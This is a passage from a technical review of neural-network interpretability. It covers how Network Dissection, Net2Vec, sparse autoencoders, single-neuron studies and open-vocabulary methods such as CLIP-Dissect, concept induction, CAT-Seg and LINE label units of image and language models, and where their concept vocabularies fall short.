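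The vertical-rails unit is a milder case, because cradles, buses and fire escapes contain enough rails to give it a formula. But the formula only lists places where rails appeared in ADE20K, so someone relying on it would not expect the unit to fire on a banister or the bars of a prison cell. Mu and Andreas looked at the pictures and chose the name themselves, and 28 of their 128 units (22%) needed a person to name them this way. Some of the 40 units they called polysemantic may also have a common pattern that nobody spotted, as happened for years with the neuron that fired for animal faces and car fronts.

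## Concepts spread over several units

A network can represent one concept in the joint activity of several units, none of which matches the concept on its own. Network Dissection scores units one at a time, so it would miss such a concept even with a perfect library.

### Rotating a layer

Earlier researchers had found single units no easier to interpret than random mixtures of units, so the default assumption was that labeling single units was not meaningful. If that were right, a unit's label would reflect only the arbitrary choice to examine single units rather than mixtures. Bau and colleagues tested this assumption by rotating AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which removed 80% of its matched concepts but no information.

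At each position in the activation maps, the layer's 256 values define a point in a space with 256 axes, one for each unit. A rotation turns the axes. If $f(x)$ stands for the original values and $Q$ for a rotation chosen at random, the new values are

$$r = Q f(x)$$

Each new value is a weighted sum of all 256 old ones. Roughly half the weights are negative, and a typical weight is about 1/16 in size because the squares of the weights add up to 1. A unit that responded only to dogs now contributes a little to every new value.

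Applying the reverse rotation $Q^T$ to the rotated values $r$ recovers the old values exactly, so if $g$ is the rest of the network, $g(Q^T r)$ gives the same prediction as before for every picture. Failing to find a unit that matches a concept therefore doesn't show that the layer lacks information about it.

The drop in matches is also evidence that units are not arbitrary directions. If most directions corresponded to some concept, the rotation would have replaced old concepts with new ones and left the total about the same. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, and fewer concepts matched the further they turned the axes. Training evidently lines up many concepts with single units. A possible cause is the step that sets negative values to zero, which treats each unit separately and so gives the original axes a special role. That would fit a result from Godfrey, Brown and colleagues,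 who trained a ResNet-50 without this step at the end of each block and found far fewer matched units.

The experiment does not show how often ordinary layers spread concepts over several units, because the researchers spread the concepts themselves by rotating the layer. Finding out requires searching for combinations of units in an unrotated layer.

### Learning a combination for each concept

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) searched for concepts spread over several units, mainly in an AlexNet trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They used Broden's pictures to learn one weight per unit for each concept.

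For the 682 concepts with suitable pixel annotations, the weights had to reproduce the annotators' masks. Each unit either fires at a position or does not, according to Network Dissection's 0.5% threshold. The method adds up the weights of the units that fire and marks the position as showing concept $c$ if the total is positive:

$$\sum_k w_{k,c}\,[a_k > T_k] > 0$$

The brackets equal 1 if unit $k$ fires and 0 otherwise. For "dog", units that respond to snouts and fur might get positive weights, and a unit that responds to sheep might get a negative one. Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights from one set of pictures and scored them on another. They also chose the best single unit on the first set, so the test used new pictures for both approaches.

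A second task was to decide whether a picture contained the concept anywhere. It covered 1,189 concepts and used each unit's average activity over the whole picture, with no threshold. The table shows the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the single unit.

| Layer | Marking the pixels | Classifying the picture |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
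| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

The improvement was often large, up to fourfold for some colours. But part of combinations' advantage in marking pixels probably comes from the threshold, which lets a single unit fire at only 0.5% of positions. One unit can therefore cover only a small part of a colour that fills a tenth of all pixels, while a combination of 128 units can cover up to 64% of positions. Colours did need about 128 units to reach their best score, while objects needed 16, and parts and materials 8.

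The classification results avoid this problem and are therefore better evidence that concepts are spread over several units. They slightly favour combinations, because the single unit used for comparison was the one with the largest weight in the full combination, and another unit might have done better on its own. Accuracy came close to its best with about 15 units for scenes and levelled off by 50 for most other categories. In a layer of 256 units, a concept is typically spread over a few dozen.

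Where combinations did worse, the usual reason was a shortage of training pictures. Of 133 such cases in the classification task for conv5, 103 had at most 20 training pictures that showed the concept. Very small objects were another reason when the task was to mark pixels.

Fong and Vedaldi ran the same tests on AlexNets trained without human labels, including networks that learned from sound and from camera motion. Combinations of units improved on single units by a factor of five or six in these networks, compared with two to four in networks trained with labels. Network Dissection found no match for 81% of the units in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on sound, and 86% in the one trained on camera motion. These two networks may hold more of Broden's concepts than Network Dissection found, because searching one unit at a time can miss concepts spread over several units.

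*Net2Vec* computes IoU only over images that contain the concept, so a combination of units is not penalized for activating on images without it. Its scores therefore cannot be compared with Network Dissection's, and they do not show how many of the concepts that no single unit matches would pass the 0.04 cut-off as combinations.

It does show that low scores contain useful information. In conv5, a unit's weight for a concept was significantly correlated with its own IoU for 82% of the concepts. Network Dissection does not match a unit that scores 0.03 for "dog" to that concept, but the unit may well be one of several that together detect dogs.

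Many units were never the best single unit for any concept. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that these units are probably not involved in detecting highly discriminative features. That does not follow, because a unit could be second best for fifty concepts and have a substantial weight in all fifty combinations. A learned combination shows that an outside classifier can detect a concept from the layer's activations, but the network's later layers may never use that information.

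### Why a network might store more concepts than it has units

Fong and Vedaldi also argue that a layer usually has far fewer units than the number of concepts a network may need to interpret a complicated scene. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 units, and Broden alone has 1,197 concepts.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example of how a network could represent concepts with fewer units. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so this saves no units, but 256 units form 32,640 pairs. If every pair stood for a concept, each unit would take part in 255 of them. If the concepts also had equal areas and never overlapped, no unit could score more than 1/255, or about 0.004, for any concept. That is a tenth of the cut-off, so no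 unit in the layer would be matched to a concept, even though the layer represented over 32,000 of them.

The scheme fails when concepts appear together. If units 1 and 2 together represent "cat" and units 3 and 4 represent "lamp", a cat in front of a lamp may activate all four units. These form six pairs, four of which represent things that are not there.

Real units have graded values, so a network can instead give each concept its own direction in the space of activity. A space with 256 axes has room for only 256 directions at right angles to each other, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/16, where 0 means a right angle. Even the closest pair among 1,197 random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.3.

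Suppose that the network reads a concept's strength by measuring how far the activity extends in that concept's direction. Each other concept that is present then adds an error of about a sixteenth of its own strength, which may be positive or negative. For $m$ other concepts, each with a strength of 1, the typical total error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{m}}{16}$$

The error is about 0.13 with four other concepts present, small enough to ignore when the concept's own strength is 1. It rises to about 0.63 with a hundred others, which makes the reading close to useless. Storing more concepts than units can therefore work only if few are present at once.

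Researchers call this arrangement superposition. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that units can also respond to unrelated things without superposition. The rotated AlexNet layer is an example. A concept that lined up with one of the 256 original units still has a direction at right angles to the others, and reversing the rotation would restore the matches. In superposition there are more concepts than axes, so no rotation can give every concept its own axis.

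### Do sparse autoencoders solve the problem?

A sparse autoencoder supplies axes beyond the individual units by turning a layer's values into a longer list of features, from which it tries to rebuild the original values. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and keeps most features at zero for any one input, though the method for doing so varies. The hope is that each concept gets its own feature if the layer stores many concepts in superposition and few are present at once.

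*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applies the technique to the early layers of an image classifier. It describes units that respond to unrelated things as a major obstacle to the original attempt to reverse engineer that network. But a better set of axes doesn't add concepts to a concept library. Broden has no shape category, so a feature that responded perfectly to one kind of curve would go unmatched, just as a curve-detecting unit would.

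In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested how well such features match human labels. They trained four kinds of autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 features, on the outputs of the image models CLIP and DINOv2. The four kinds differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. The labels came from a collection of bird photographs with 312 attributes, such as belly pattern, and from the everyday scenes in COCO. Each label applied to a whole picture, so the researchers could not check where in a picture a feature responded.

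Klotz and colleagues treated each feature as on or off and compared it with each label using F1, which ranks candidates in the same order as IoU. They then allowed up to three features per label:

1. Choose the feature that best fits the pictures with the label.
2. Set aside the pictures that this feature already covers.
3. Choose the feature that best fits the remaining pictures, join it to the first with OR, and stop if the overall score does not improve.

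Groups of features did consistently better than single features, so concepts are also spread over several autoencoder features. Klotz and colleagues give the example of "striped belly" split between a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies. Their procedure would handle that case badly, because joining the two with OR also selects birds with striped wings and plain bellies. The procedure works better when separate features cover different kinds of striped belly.

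A feature can fit a label without responding to what the label names. If most birds of one species have striped bellies, a feature that responds to the species will fit the label "striped belly" quite well. To detect this, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as whether a bird's belly is plain or striped. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand.

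Their Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) measures whether the matched features react correctly:

$$\mathrm{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

$\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in the features matched to the added attribute, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the average change in those matched to the removed one. A group counts as on if any of its features is on. Suppose the "striped" group switches on in 40 of 100 pairs, the "plain" group switches off in 30, and nothing else changes. The score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7, out of a possible 2. The edits to the everyday scenes only removed objects, so the maximum there is 1.

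The results for CLIP depended on the kind of autoencoder. The match scores below measure improvement over an untrained autoencoder of the same size, because a longer list of features produces more matches by chance.

| Autoencoder | Match score, birds | TAPAScore, birds | TAPAScore, everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Rises up to 2,048 features | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls beyond roughly 1,000 features |
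| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 | Follows the match score | Falls beyond roughly 1,000 features |
| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256 | Follows the match score | Peaks at 2,048 |
| JumpReLU | Dips, then rises up to 4,096 | Roughly stable | Falls only at 4,096 |

More features can make the alignment worse, though they didn't in every case. The TopK result for birds is the most worrying, because as the number of features grew, they fitted the labels on ordinary photographs better but responded less to the edits. Perhaps a longer list has room for features specific to a species, which fit an attribute's label but don't react when only the attribute changes. Klotz and colleagues recommend a moderate number of features.

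Every autoencoder performed much worse than ordinary classifiers that learned a weighted combination of CLIP's original activations for each bird attribute or object type, similar to the combinations in *Net2Vec*. Much of CLIP's information about the labelled concepts was therefore available in its activations but not in any small group of autoencoder features.

The study also does not show what the other features represent. With at most three features for each of 312 bird attributes, no more than 936 of the 4,096 features could get a label. At least 77% would have none, however good the autoencoder was. An unlabeled feature might detect a pose or a kind of background that nobody annotated, or an accidental mixture that a person could make no sense of. As with an unmatched unit, the labels cannot show which of these it is.

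Autoencoders have also disappointed researchers who study language models. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams got different features from the same model, and a feature thought to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

### The return to single neurons

By late 2026 some researchers had concluded that the original units were easier to understand than most of the field believed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing units in InceptionV1, where one neuron fired for both animal faces and the fronts of cars.

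Cammarata's main evidence from image models is a set of retrained networks. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones had broader neurons, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car.

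This is a good answer to the counting argument, which assumes that a network must represent every concept separately. A small network may distinguish between fewer concepts.

The essay also reconsiders an influential example of superposition that Cammarata helped publish in 2020, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no second published circuit with the right form. The same doubt applies to *Net2Vec*, where a classifier that the researchers added reads the combinations. But a lack of published examples is weak evidence that networks never store concepts this way, especially if few people have looked for them recently.

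If Cammarata is right, many neurons will still fail to match anything in Broden. In passages quoted by thezvi, he reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. He suggests trying to describe neurons without using groups of nouns. Broden consists mostly of nouns, so it is badly suited to neurons like these. A picture of a car might activate a pose neuron, a wheel neuron and a neuron for shiny surfaces, all of them understandable, even though no single neuron's activation matches the outline of the car.

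The figures for language models are less directly relevant. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative values as separate "poles" and estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. If 90% of poles had one job and the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one job at each pole, and those two jobs might differ. Network Dissection uses only a unit's highest values, so it would never label a negative pole. AlexNet's units have no negative pole after the step that sets negative values to zero, but units in newer image networks can have one.

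The rise from earlier figures is also hard to interpret. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, but in a different model, and thezvi warns against comparing the two figures directly. Hindustan Times reports a comparison on the same model, GPT-2 XL, in which Cammarata now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Even in that comparison, the tools and the standard of judgement changed between the two studies. Neel Nanda argues that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

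*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, reports firmer tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that sends each piece of text to a few of its many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups to zero increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one role that mattered far more than the rest, though some were mixed. Written descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the test compared passages where it fired with random text. Telling a passage about dogs from random text is much easier than telling it from one about wolves, so a description could pass this test and still be too broad.

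Tigges and colleagues also found that neurons have most of their influence when their values are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This partly supports Network Dissection's focus on high values, but its threshold, which keeps only the top 0.5% of values, would exclude most of the upper range and all of the lower one.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) define a neuron's meaning by what it adds to the model's output, rather than only by the texts that activate it. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

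One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" in the output in two unrelated contexts: the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of the last of the four Gospels. The neuron looks mixed when judged by its inputs, but it has the same effect on the output both times, and that effect comes from its negative values. An automated description of the texts that activate it does not mention John. An image unit could likewise respond to pictures with nothing visible in common and still have one consistent effect on the network's answer. Comparing the unit with annotated pixels would not reveal that effect.

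Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and they do not claim that each concept has its own neuron. But the neurons they changed generally represented concepts related to that fact. Knowledge can therefore be spread over many units that people can still understand one by one, which is compatible with the results in *Net2Vec*.

The number of units involved may also grow with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models need for each piece of text to keep the rise in prediction error to at most 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if each of those neurons had a clear label, a reader would have to combine a great many labels to explain one prediction.

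Learned combinations still work better when the goal is only to detect whether a concept is present. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

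## What larger and open vocabularies recover

Broden takes a lot of work to extend because people have to outline every concept by hand. Since 2020, researchers have replaced more and more of that work with trained models. The table lists six replacements, with Network Dissection for comparison. Most offer a far wider choice of words, but only two still check where in a picture a unit fires.

| Method | Source of the words | What links words to pictures | Compares locations? |
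|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection (2017) | Broden's 1,197 concepts | Masks drawn by people | Yes |
| Trained segmentation model (2020) | 1,825 concepts | Masks drawn by the model | Yes |
| CLIP-Dissect | Any word list | A model that matches pictures with text | No |
| MILAN (2022) | A captioning model | Descriptions of the regions where the unit fires | Only to write the description |
| Concept induction (2023 to 2026) | About 2 million Wikipedia classes | Names of annotated objects | No |
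| Open-vocabulary masks (2025) | Any word list | Masks drawn by a model for each word | Yes |
| LINE (2026) | A language model | Pictures from an image generator | No |

### A segmentation model in place of annotators

The 2020 list has 1,825 concepts, about half as many again as Broden, but only about 480 distinct names, roughly 40% of Broden's total. The segmentation model that Bau and colleagues used could mark 335 objects, 25 materials and 11 colours, compared with 584, 32 and 11 in Broden. The 2020 list had no textures or scenes. It also had 1,452 parts, but only 112 of these were named parts like "leg". Bau and colleagues made the other 1,340 by cutting each object's bounding box in half to give a top, a bottom, a left and a right.

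The halves restore some of the positional information missing from Broden. A unit that fires only on the upper half of people now has a matching concept.

The larger gain was in the choice of images. A trained segmentation model can mark any photograph, so Bau and colleagues could score the VGG-16 scene classifier on held-out photographs of the 365 kinds of scene it was trained on. They could also label units in a kitchen-generating network using the images it generated. This mattered because Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the choice of probe images changes about half of a layer's labels. But the segmentation model was trained on ADE20K, so it could not mark anything that ADE20K's annotators had never named.

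### Words matched to whole pictures

CLIP-Dissect labels each unit with the word that best fits its most activating pictures. It compares words with whole pictures and needs no masks, so it can use far longer lists than Broden's. In the comparison by Zaigrajew and colleagues, it chose from the 20,000 most common English words, about 17 times as many entries as Broden has. However, it reduces each unit's response to one number per picture. A unit that fires on wheels and one that fires on the road under a car would look much alike, since both respond to pictures of cars.

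A long list also contains many words that make poor labels. One neuron in DINOv3, an image network trained without human labels, responds to hares. CLIP-Dissect labeled it "rental", while INVERT, the method by Bykov and colleagues, labeled it "leporid" (a hare or rabbit) using ImageNet's much shorter vocabulary.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested how well labels predict a unit's activity over a whole dataset. They used SigLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits a picture, to score each label against the pictures, and correlated those ratings with the unit's activity. Averaged over six networks, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT both scored 0.024, so CLIP-Dissect's list of 20,000 words brought no overall advantage. Vocabulary wasn't the only factor, because the two methods also choose their words differently and three of the networks had learned ImageNet's own categories. On the two networks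 trained to recognise places, CLIP-Dissect did somewhat better, scoring 0.029 against INVERT's 0.020 on one and 0.024 against 0.016 on the other. A general vocabulary may help more when ImageNet's names suit the network less well.

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, write that naming features in a single pass of this kind takes little effort but is likely to miss a concept's exact boundaries. They prefer to have an automated agent make or edit pictures to test, for example, whether a feature follows an object's colour or its shape. This takes several rounds per feature, which they consider impractical for thousands of features but feasible for a few dozen.

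### Descriptions without a list

MILAN, which Hernandez and colleagues published in 2022, does away with the list. Its captioning model learned from descriptions that people had written, and it can produce a phrase such as "the corner of a room" that no dictionary contains. If $E$ stands for the image regions where a unit fires most strongly, MILAN looks for the description $d$ with the highest value of

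$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The first term rewards descriptions that fit the regions. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises descriptions that would fit almost anything, such as "an object". Location therefore affects the description MILAN generates, but MILAN never compares that description with a mask of the thing it names.

Evaluating such descriptions is itself a problem. The MILAN paper compares its output with human descriptions of the same units. Kopf and colleagues object that annotators usually see only the images that activate a unit most strongly, so agreement with the annotators doesn't show that a description fits the unit's wider behaviour.

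Free descriptions can also be too specific or too general. Zaigrajew and colleagues find MILAN's too specific to capture broad concepts. A later method, Describe-and-Dissect, captions cropped pictures and has a language model summarise the captions. They find its labels too general, such as "various perched creatures". Yet on the two place networks, Describe-and-Dissect had the highest correlations of the four methods tested, 0.064 and 0.057. A vague description can evidently be more accurate than a precise one that covers only part of what a unit responds to.

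### Two million classes from Wikipedia

Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, drew their labels from a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. They studied a network that distinguishes ten kinds of scene, and labelled the 64 neurons of a late layer in which each neuron produces one value per picture. Their method, concept induction, has four steps:

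1. Run 1,370 ADE20K pictures through the network. Pictures that bring a neuron to at least 80% of its highest value become positive examples, and those that leave it at 20% or less become negative ones.
2. Take the names of the objects annotated in each picture and find the Wikipedia classes with exactly the same names.
3. Search for the class, or combination of classes, that best separates the positive examples from the negative ones.
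4. Search Google Images for that label and see whether the new pictures activate the neuron.

The method uses the annotators' lists of objects but ignores their outlines, so it does not test location.

The figure of two million overstates the choice of labels, because a class can become a label only if it is the name of an annotated object in a picture or a broader class above that name. The broader classes are an improvement on Broden, where a pixel labelled "cat" does not count as "animal". But the hierarchy does not help with patterns that the annotators did not name.

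The fourth step is the most useful because it tests each label on pictures that were not used to choose it. Many labels failed this test. "Plank, casserole" separated the original examples with 99.8% accuracy, but only 3.75% of the new pictures activated the neuron. For "dishcloth, toaster", the figures were 99.9% and 16%. Accuracy on the original examples was above 96% for every active neuron, so it was little help in distinguishing good labels from bad ones.

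Dalal and colleagues counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of the new pictures activated the neuron, and 20 labels met this threshold. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) repeated the procedure in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, using a different network and set of annotated scenes. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of these neurons responded significantly more strongly to pictures of their own label than to those of other labels.

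The test was probably easier to pass than the papers' descriptions suggest. Both say a picture activates a neuron only if the neuron reaches 80% of its highest value. But Sen Sarma and colleagues report that 53% of unrelated pictures activated one "snowy mountain" neuron, whose median value was 0.23 on unrelated pictures and 5.99 on snowy mountains. The threshold therefore cannot have been above 0.23, which is far below 80% of the neuron's highest value. The percentages throughout the table fit a rule that counts any value above zero. If that was the rule, a neuron could pass with only weak activity on four fifths of the pictures, and the 29 significant differences are better evidence than the 32 confirmations.

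Many of the confirmed labels are also close to the ten categories the network was trained to recognize. For example, six of the 32 neurons have the label "snowy mountain", which is one of those categories.

### Masks for any word

La Rosa and Gilpin widened the vocabulary while still locating each concept in the picture. They used CAT-Seg, a segmentation model that takes a picture and a list of words and assigns each pixel the word that fits it best. CAT-Seg builds on a model trained to match pictures with text, so it can mark things that its segmentation training never covered. Otherwise, they followed the procedure they used on the bird classifier, with a separate formula for each of five activity ranges.

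To find out whether CAT-Seg's masks are good enough, La Rosa and Gilpin also tried the procedure on ADE20K's validation images, which have human masks. They labelled 512 units of a ResNet18 trained on places, once with the human masks and once with CAT-Seg's. Both runs used the ADE20K word list, so the comparison tests the masks but not the effect of a wider vocabulary.

| Activity range | Labels in common | Average IoU, human masks | Average IoU, model's masks |
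|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 86% | 0.219 | 0.212 |
| 2 | 91% | 0.132 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 82% | 0.102 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 70% | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| 5 (strongest) | 56% | 0.070 | 0.079 |

The two runs agree most in the weakest ranges, but agreement is least meaningful there because the search often falls back on the same uninformative default labels whatever the unit does. In the strongest range, which is the closest to what Network Dissection examines, 44% of the labels differ.

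The two sets of masks produce different words for almost half of the labels, but this difference does not show in the scores, which are nearly equal in every range. The gap of 0.009 in the strongest range is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.044 between units. In a user study, people also gave both kinds of label the same average rating, 3.53 out of 5, for whether the concepts appeared where the units fired.

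La Rosa and Gilpin sorted the disagreements in two ways. They used WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, to look for a broader word that covered both labels. They also measured how often the conflicting concepts appeared together in the relevant pictures. As a share of all concepts, the disagreements were:

- 4% that a broader word could unify.
- 8% where the concepts appeared together in more than 75% of the pictures, such as "mountain" and "hill" or "traffic light" and "road".
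- 17% where they appeared together in more than half.
- 19% where they appeared together less often or never.

These add up to 48%, slightly more than the 44% of labels that differed, so the two counts may not cover exactly the same cases.

The first two groups are mostly harmless. One unit was labelled "CD player" with human masks and "video player" with the model's, and a reader would probably expect similar behaviour from both. But these groups make up only a quarter of the disagreements. The last group is more worrying, because the two labels would lead a reader to expect activity in largely different pictures. Some differences were mistakes by the model, which often marked vertical tanks as arcade machines. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute most of the 17% and 19% to the word list, which lacked a name for what the unit responded to, so both searches returned only approximate labels.

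CAT-Seg's masks also get worse when the list is too short. In a sample of 50 units tested with Pascal VOC, which labels only 20 kinds of object, the average IoU in the strongest range was 0.051 with CAT-Seg's masks and 0.077 with human ones. CAT-Seg has to give every pixel a word from the list, so it probably labels a wall as whichever of the 20 objects the wall most resembles.

### Adding a missing word

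An open vocabulary lets researchers repair the concept list after seeing where it fails. La Rosa and Gilpin start from a label that looks doubtful and compare two sets of pictures in which the unit is active. The first set contains the doubtful concept, and in the second the rest of the label does not apply. If the pictures suggest something the label doesn't name, a person adds a word for it, the model redraws the masks, and the search runs again.

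For example, unit 1 of the place classifier seemed to respond to shops and shop windows, which ADE20K's list does not include. With both human and model masks, the search returned related concepts such as "trade name", the label for brand names on signs. The formula's IoU was 0.093. After La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing words, the new label included them and scored higher.

Before the repair, the unit already scored more than twice Network Dissection's cut-off, so the missing word left it with a slightly wrong label rather than no label. This is likely to happen often when a library lacks a concept but contains something that commonly appears alongside it.

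The search ignores an added word if it fits worse than the alternatives, so the person who adds it does not decide the label. This safeguard is limited, because La Rosa and Gilpin thought of "shop window" by looking at the unit's pictures and then scored it on the same dataset. A test on new photographs, like the one in concept induction, would be more convincing. Adding a word also changes the masks of other words in the same list, since they compete for the same pixels. La Rosa and Gilpin saw no large changes in other labels as a result, but warn that a much better list could cause some.

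### A search by language model and image generator

Zaigrajew and colleagues automated the suggestion of new words with LINE. It starts with the names of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and finds the five that activate a unit most strongly, then adds five random ones for variety. Each round then works as follows:

1. A language model reads the list of words and their scores and proposes a new concept.
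2. An image generator makes five pictures of it.
3. The unit's average activity on these pictures becomes the concept's score, and the concept joins the list.

After ten rounds, the language model proposes one more concept to sum up the three best, and the highest-scoring concept becomes the label.

The search for a concept to describe one unit in a place classifier began with "pool table" (scoring 0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). In the third round, the language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46. No concept from the next seven rounds scored higher, and the closing summary, "table-based exercise", scored only 0.66.

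On average, 25% of the final labels were not in the starting vocabulary, and the share reached 44% in some cases. Zaigrajew and colleagues take this as evidence that fixed vocabularies often miss the best label. The figures come from six networks, with 100 units taken from layers near the output of each.

The starting list came from ImageNet, so these figures don't estimate what Broden lacks. They also depend on the length of that list. When Zaigrajew and colleagues kept only a random tenth of the names, the share of new labels rose to as much as 58%. A longer search would also raise the share, since two of the networks were still gaining better labels after the tenth round.

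A new label isn't always better, and it may not even name a concept that people have. LINE labeled one neuron in DINOv3 "longhorned vehicle". CLIP-Dissect labeled the same neuron "elk" and INVERT labeled it "antelope", so it probably responds to animals with horns or antlers.

### How much better are the new labels?

The label "longhorned vehicle" scored a high 0.95 on CoSy, a benchmark by Kopf and colleagues. CoSy uses an image generator to make pictures of a label, then compares the unit's response to them with its response to ordinary photographs. AUC is the chance that a generated picture activates the unit more than an ordinary photograph does. The mean activation difference is the gap between the average responses, in standard deviations of the response to ordinary photographs. LINE averaged an AUC of 0.95 and a mean activation difference of 3.71, and CLIP-Dissect came second with 0.84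 and 2.74.

CoSy can distinguish correct labels from random ones. Kopf and colleagues tested it on the output neurons of a ResNet18, whose correct labels they knew. Correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.47 for random ones.

Telling a correct label from a nearly correct one is harder, and Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that neither of CoSy's measures passes both of the 2025 label tests. Suppose a unit responds to all red fruit but is labeled "strawberry". Every generated picture of a strawberry activates it, so both scores are high. The label leaves out cherries and raspberries, but these barely lower the scores because they appear in so few of the ordinary photographs. LINE's search has the same bias because it looks for the concept whose pictures activate the unit most, without checking what else activates it. This may be why the closing summaries, which are meant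 to be more general, rarely score highest.

The correlation with SigLIP's ratings does count activity that a label fails to predict, and correlation is one of the measures that passed the label tests. Here LINE's lead is much smaller:

| Label | AUC | Mean activation difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| Best word in LINE's starting list | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
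| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| INVERT, three concepts | 0.88 | 2.25 | 0.051 |
| LINE, three concepts | 0.96 | 3.86 | 0.072 |

The search for new words raised the average correlation by only 0.002, and in three of the six networks the best word in the starting list did better than LINE's final choice. If the whole gain came from the quarter of units that received a new label, the correlation for those units rose by about 0.008 on average. New words therefore seem to help a little, but far less than they appear to on the other two measures.

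Allowing more words per label helped much more. Joining LINE's three best concepts raised the correlation from 0.047 to 0.072. INVERT with three concepts from ImageNet's vocabulary scored 0.051, slightly above LINE with a single generated label. For many units, being limited to one word may be a bigger problem than lacking the right word.

All these correlations are tiny. A value of 0.047 means that the label accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in a unit's activity. The correlations are probably low partly because of SigLIP, and without knowing what a perfect label would score, it is safer to use the figures only to compare methods.

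Zaigrajew and colleagues also checked some labels by editing photographs. When an image model removed a volcano from one picture and a steam train from another, the units with those labels almost stopped activating. Someone has to check the edits, though, because the image model sometimes left the object in place or changed something else, and a failed test is then weak evidence about the label.

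### What still has no name

Every method in this section needs a person or a language model to propose the right word. La Rosa and Gilpin's users write the list themselves, and LINE's language model works from the words it already has. LINE labelled one unit in an ImageNet classifier "graduation attire", but another method, which optimises the text prompt for an image generator, produced pictures that activated the unit more strongly. Zaigrajew and colleagues think LINE failed partly because none of its starting words related to what the unit detects. The language model can also keep proposing variations on one idea. In the weightlifting example, it spent the remaining rounds on bars, weights and iron, and twice proposed words already on the list. If the unit also responded to something unrelated to gyms, the search would probably have missed it.

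Specialised subjects make this worse, because the language model has to know the concept and the image generator has to be able to draw it. Zaigrajew and colleagues say medical and satellite images are likely to cause problems. Stammer and colleagues think people should still check the names that automated methods propose.

Giving a segmentation model the whole dictionary is not yet practical, because CAT-Seg and similar models score every word at every pixel before choosing one. For 10,000 words and a 512-by-512-pixel image, that is 2.6 billion scores, or about 10 gigabytes at the usual four bytes each. More words also mean more arbitrary choices. If "cat" and "animal" are in the same list, each cat pixel can have only one of those labels, and which one depends on the model's training. La Rosa and Gilpin therefore recommend separate lists for general and specific words, which the search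 can then combine.

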